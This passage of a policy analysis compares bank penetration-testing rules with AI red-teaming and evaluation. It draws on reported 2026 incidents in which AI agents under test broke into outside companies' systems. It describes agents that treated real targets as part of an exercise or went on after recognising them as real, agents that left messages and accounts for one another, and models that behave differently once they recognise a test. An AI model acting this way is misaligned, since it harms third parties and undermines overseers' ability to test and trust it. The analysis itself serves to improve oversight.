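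The proposal's most important condition is that the developer should not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic were the only judges under their policies at the time. Developers have some reason to resist this condition, because anyone who wants dangerous answers can claim to be a researcher. The requirement to follow disclosure practice would exclude some of these people, but someone would still have to decide the difficult cases. Penetration testing largely avoids the problem because the client knows the testers' names before they start.

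Sinha and colleagues propose that the host organisation should define the scope, give reasonable legal protection and allow publication after a grace period, while the testers should stay within the limits and report flaws responsibly. The EU's Code of Practice now sets similar expectations for its signatories.

But a developer cannot give permission on behalf of another company. It is also unclear who, if anyone, commits an offence when a model breaks into a third party's system. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act applies only to a person who knows the access is unauthorised, and Anthropic says its staff did not know its models could reach the internet. However, the more serious offence of impairing a computer covers recklessness, and evaluators who give a model internet access without controls after these incidents will find it harder to claim they did not know the risk.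 A contract for such tests should name the party responsible for isolation and for warning anyone affected.

### Secrecy and models that recognise a test

CBEST and TIBER-EU keep a test secret from the defenders so that they behave as they normally would. This rule carries over to AI developers with little change, since they also have defenders, such as the staff who answer alerts about models' behaviour. A small control team could harmlessly simulate a model breaking its limits, tell nobody else, and time how long it takes someone to stop the run. A covert test can expose weaknesses like OpenAI's failure to connect the signs from May with the outage in July.

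Keeping a test secret from the model is much harder. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the runs it does not recognise as tests and in none of the others. If it recognises 80% of test runs, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 1% of them (0.2 × 5%). Running the test 10,000 times would make the 1% estimate more precise, but the model would still misbehave in 5% of the runs it does not recognise as tests.

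The incidents also show the opposite error, in which Anthropic's models attacked real companies partly because they treated them as part of an exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded on weak evidence that it was in a simulation. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real but continued, while a newer research model stopped when it worked this out. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three separate incidents. AISI does not yet know when its agents treated their actions as real in their reasoning.

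Realistic details make a test harder for the model to recognise, but they also make it harder for the model to tell a real company from an invented one. Naming the permitted systems is safer, although it may reveal that the model is in a test. In hacking tests on powerful agents, evaluators should put safety first because they are risking other people's computers. They can study behaviour in everyday tasks separately, in environments with no connection to outside systems. They should also report how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, though a model may recognise one without mentioning it in its reasoning.

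### The leg-up and the missing safeguards

When AI evaluators remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them, they give it a kind of leg-up. The result is easy to misread, as it is with a leg-up in a bank test.

TIBER-EU advises keeping the bank's other defences on during a test, whereas AI evaluators often switch off the controls that would keep a model from attacking outsiders. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. OpenAI later found that running a model with the product's software and standing instructions could cut the rate at which it compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

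A behavior that appears in 10% of runs with the bare model might appear in only 0.1% with the product version. Reports should give both figures, since the EU's Code already has developers compare the two kinds of risk. They should also list every safeguard the evaluators switched off, just as CBEST testers have to record any leg-up they receive. If a safeguard also restrained the model, the evaluators need to set up an outside barrier before removing it.

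### A break-in and a failure rate

A penetration-test report doesn't translate directly to AI systems, mainly because a successful break-in will usually work again, while one harmful answer from a model is very little evidence of how often it will give another.

Suppose evaluators send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 1%, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. But a 1% rate would still produce about 10,000 failures in a million such requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, the evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure.

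This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Each trial is independent of the others.
- The test requests are a random sample of the requests the model will receive in use.
- The scoring catches every failure.
- The model and its safeguards stay the same.

AISI's test did not meet the first assumption, because the 122 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. Dividing 10 by 122 gives a rate of about 8%, but the usual margin of error would be too narrow. The runs also involved seven models, and one of them, Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions.

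An adaptive attacker breaks the second assumption, most simply by trying again. If a request works 1% of the time, someone who sends it 300 times has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of succeeding at least once, which is enough if the answer could help build a weapon.

The attacker can also search for better wording, so random trials, however many, can't put an upper limit on how often the attacker will succeed. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 always defeats the safeguards. A random sample of 300 phrasings has a 97% chance (0.9999^300) of missing it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time and pass it to others, which raises the safeguards' failure rate against those users from 0.01% to 100%.

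A report on testing an AI system therefore needs two kinds of evidence. Random trials estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use. Attacks by skilled testers, with stated limits on time and attempts, show how hard it is to deliberately make the model fail. These attacks are closer to a penetration test.

### Minimum effort

DORA's minimum of 12 weeks for the attack stops a bank from buying a short test and presenting it as a thorough one. AI developers could also present a short test as thorough, so the reason for the rule applies to them. But calendar time is a poor measure of how thorough an automated test is, because a developer with enough computers could run 300 attempts in an afternoon or spread ten over 12 weeks.

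For repeated automated tests, it is better to set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum amount of computing power for each attempt. According to OpenAI, agents that used extremely large amounts of reasoning drove most of the Hugging Face incident. A test that cut every run short might have met a minimum of several thousand attempts and still missed the behaviour. Human attackers should have a separate minimum in working days, because they need time to study how the model responds and devise new approaches.

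A high minimum can cause problems if agents use it up on tasks they cannot solve. A run in which the agent correctly reports that a task is impossible should count as meeting the requirement, so that evaluators have no reason to make the agent continue.

### Retests and repairs that don't hold

PCI DSS requires a new test after a significant change, and its list of such changes covers hardware, software, data flows and suppliers. Developers may change a model's training, standing instructions, tools or safeguards many times between major releases, too often to run a 12-week test after each change. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. OpenAI's hundredfold difference came from the software and instructions around a model, which a network engineer might regard as configuration.

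A workable rule would require the developer to run an automated set of known attacks after every change, since these are easy to repeat. A new model, new access to tools or the internet, or the removal of a safeguard would also require testing by human attackers. The developer would still have to judge which other changes need human testing, as a shop does under PCI DSS.

Checking a repair takes more attempts on an AI system than on a server. If an attack worked in 20% of tries and the repair did nothing, a tester who repeats the attack ten times still has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of seeing no success. With 30 tries, that chance falls to about 0.1%. But 30 failures in a row only suggest that the old attack works less often. An attacker may get the same answer by changing a few words, so the retest should include variations that the developer did not see while making the repair.

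Many AI weaknesses have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues give the example of images altered so that image-recognition systems misclassify them, a problem researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress. Traditional security has similar cases, including Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors. Engineers block known attacks, make new ones harder and add other defences around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues recommend reporting the general weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate instance, which would let a developer close one instance without claiming to have fixed the class.

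The remediation plan carries over in a weaker form. It should list the attacks that no longer work and describe what will limit the damage when a new one does. Even this isn't possible for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't repair other people's copies.

### No agreed scale for severity

A security tester can start from a public score for a known software flaw and adjust it if needed, but AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. Suppose one attack makes a model write an insult half the time, and another gets dangerous instructions out of it once in 1,000 tries. The first would rank higher on a scale based on how often an attack works, but much lower on one based on harm.

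*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes that a result should count as a finding only if the tester shows a feasible way for an adversary to influence the system and connects the resulting behaviour to a failure of something the system is supposed to do. If the payroll bank gave its staff an AI assistant, getting it to change an account number in a payroll file would count, but getting it to write a rude poem would not.

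This works well for a system with a defined job, much as CBEST links each finding to a business service. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which people use for thousands of jobs. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) suggests settling some of this during planning by asking what is under test, which threat and vulnerability the testers are looking for, and how they will judge success. The answers would make a rating easier to interpret, but two developers could still choose different criteria.

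Judgements of the test incidents differed widely. AISI found no resulting harm but still published an account because the behaviour was sustained and new. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini had stopped itself after entering the three companies' systems and that no announcement was needed because its safety checks had worked. A common scale would prevent a developer from treating entry into a third party's system as a success merely because nothing worse followed.

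### Accreditation

Irregular's role makes a good case for accreditation. The firm's test environments contributed to incidents at four developers, and each developer could check the firm's work mainly through its own contract. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm has repaired the problems, added safeguards and made sure those affected were told. An accrediting body like CREST could inspect such repairs and suspend a firm that concealed an incident.

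But CREST's examinations test people's skill at attacking networks, and a lack of that skill did not cause these incidents. OpenAI and AISI have plenty of experts, and their tests went wrong too. Anthropic describes its case as a misunderstanding with Irregular, which certification would not have prevented. An examination in attacking models would also become outdated quickly, because a technique that works on one generation of models may fail on the next.

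Inspecting firms, rather than examining individual testers, is the practice most worth copying. An accreditor could check how a firm isolates its tests, who monitors them, how it verifies that they can't reach the internet, and whom it tells when something goes wrong. These requirements would stay relevant longer than a list of jailbreaks. They should apply to developers and government testers as well as outside firms.

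### What regulators and outside reviewers can see

Under CBEST, the regulator helps set the scope, attends meetings and can ask for every draft of the report. Reviewers of AI developers often have to accept the developer's terms instead. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only the events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The first message between its agents dates from 12 May, and an internal team saw warning signs later that month. The two groups could therefore study how the agents worked together in July, but could not independently examine why nobody had acted earlier.

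A separate pilot gave the same groups much deeper access to OpenAI's code, documents and staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, whereas PCI DSS would require a retest.

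Developers worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. Detailed reports could also help attackers, so CBEST firms remove server names and commands before their regulator sees the results. Some redaction is therefore reasonable, as long as the regulator can see what kind of information is missing and ask for it. The regulator should also decide which dates and systems a review covers.

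Regulators need to be able to search the full test records, or have someone independent do it for them, because a small sample can easily miss rare failures. An official who read 300 of Anthropic's 141,006 test records at random would have had about a 1.3% chance of finding any of the six bad runs.

### Reports across the sector

The Bank of England publishes anonymised findings so that banks can learn from each other's tests. The 2026 incidents suggest that AI developers would benefit even more from sharing findings. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure and found all three of its incidents within two days. The earliest dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the organisations it could reach had noticed the break-ins. An earlier warning might have prompted the review before some of the later runs.

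Anonymity will not protect AI developers as well as it protects banks, because there are few companies at the frontier and a description of the model or the test may be enough to identify one. This gives developers a reason to report less. The Record noted that Irregular's account omitted the total number of incidents. Google's incident became public through the Wall Street Journal in September, four months after the test.

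In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president called for policymakers to have reliable facts about what AI systems have done. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three US agencies, including NIST, published voluntary practices in October 2026 that define "control incidents" as cases in which highly capable agents break the limits on their task or on human oversight without anyone directing them to. The article argues for a common record of control incidents and near misses that includes the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects.

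Such a record should also include the number of runs. The Bank of England's reports lack the equivalent figure, the number of failed attempts. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs and Anthropic in about 0.004%. However, AISI had given its agents internet access, while most of Anthropic's runs probably could not reach anything outside the test environment, so the figures do not show which organisation's tests were safer.
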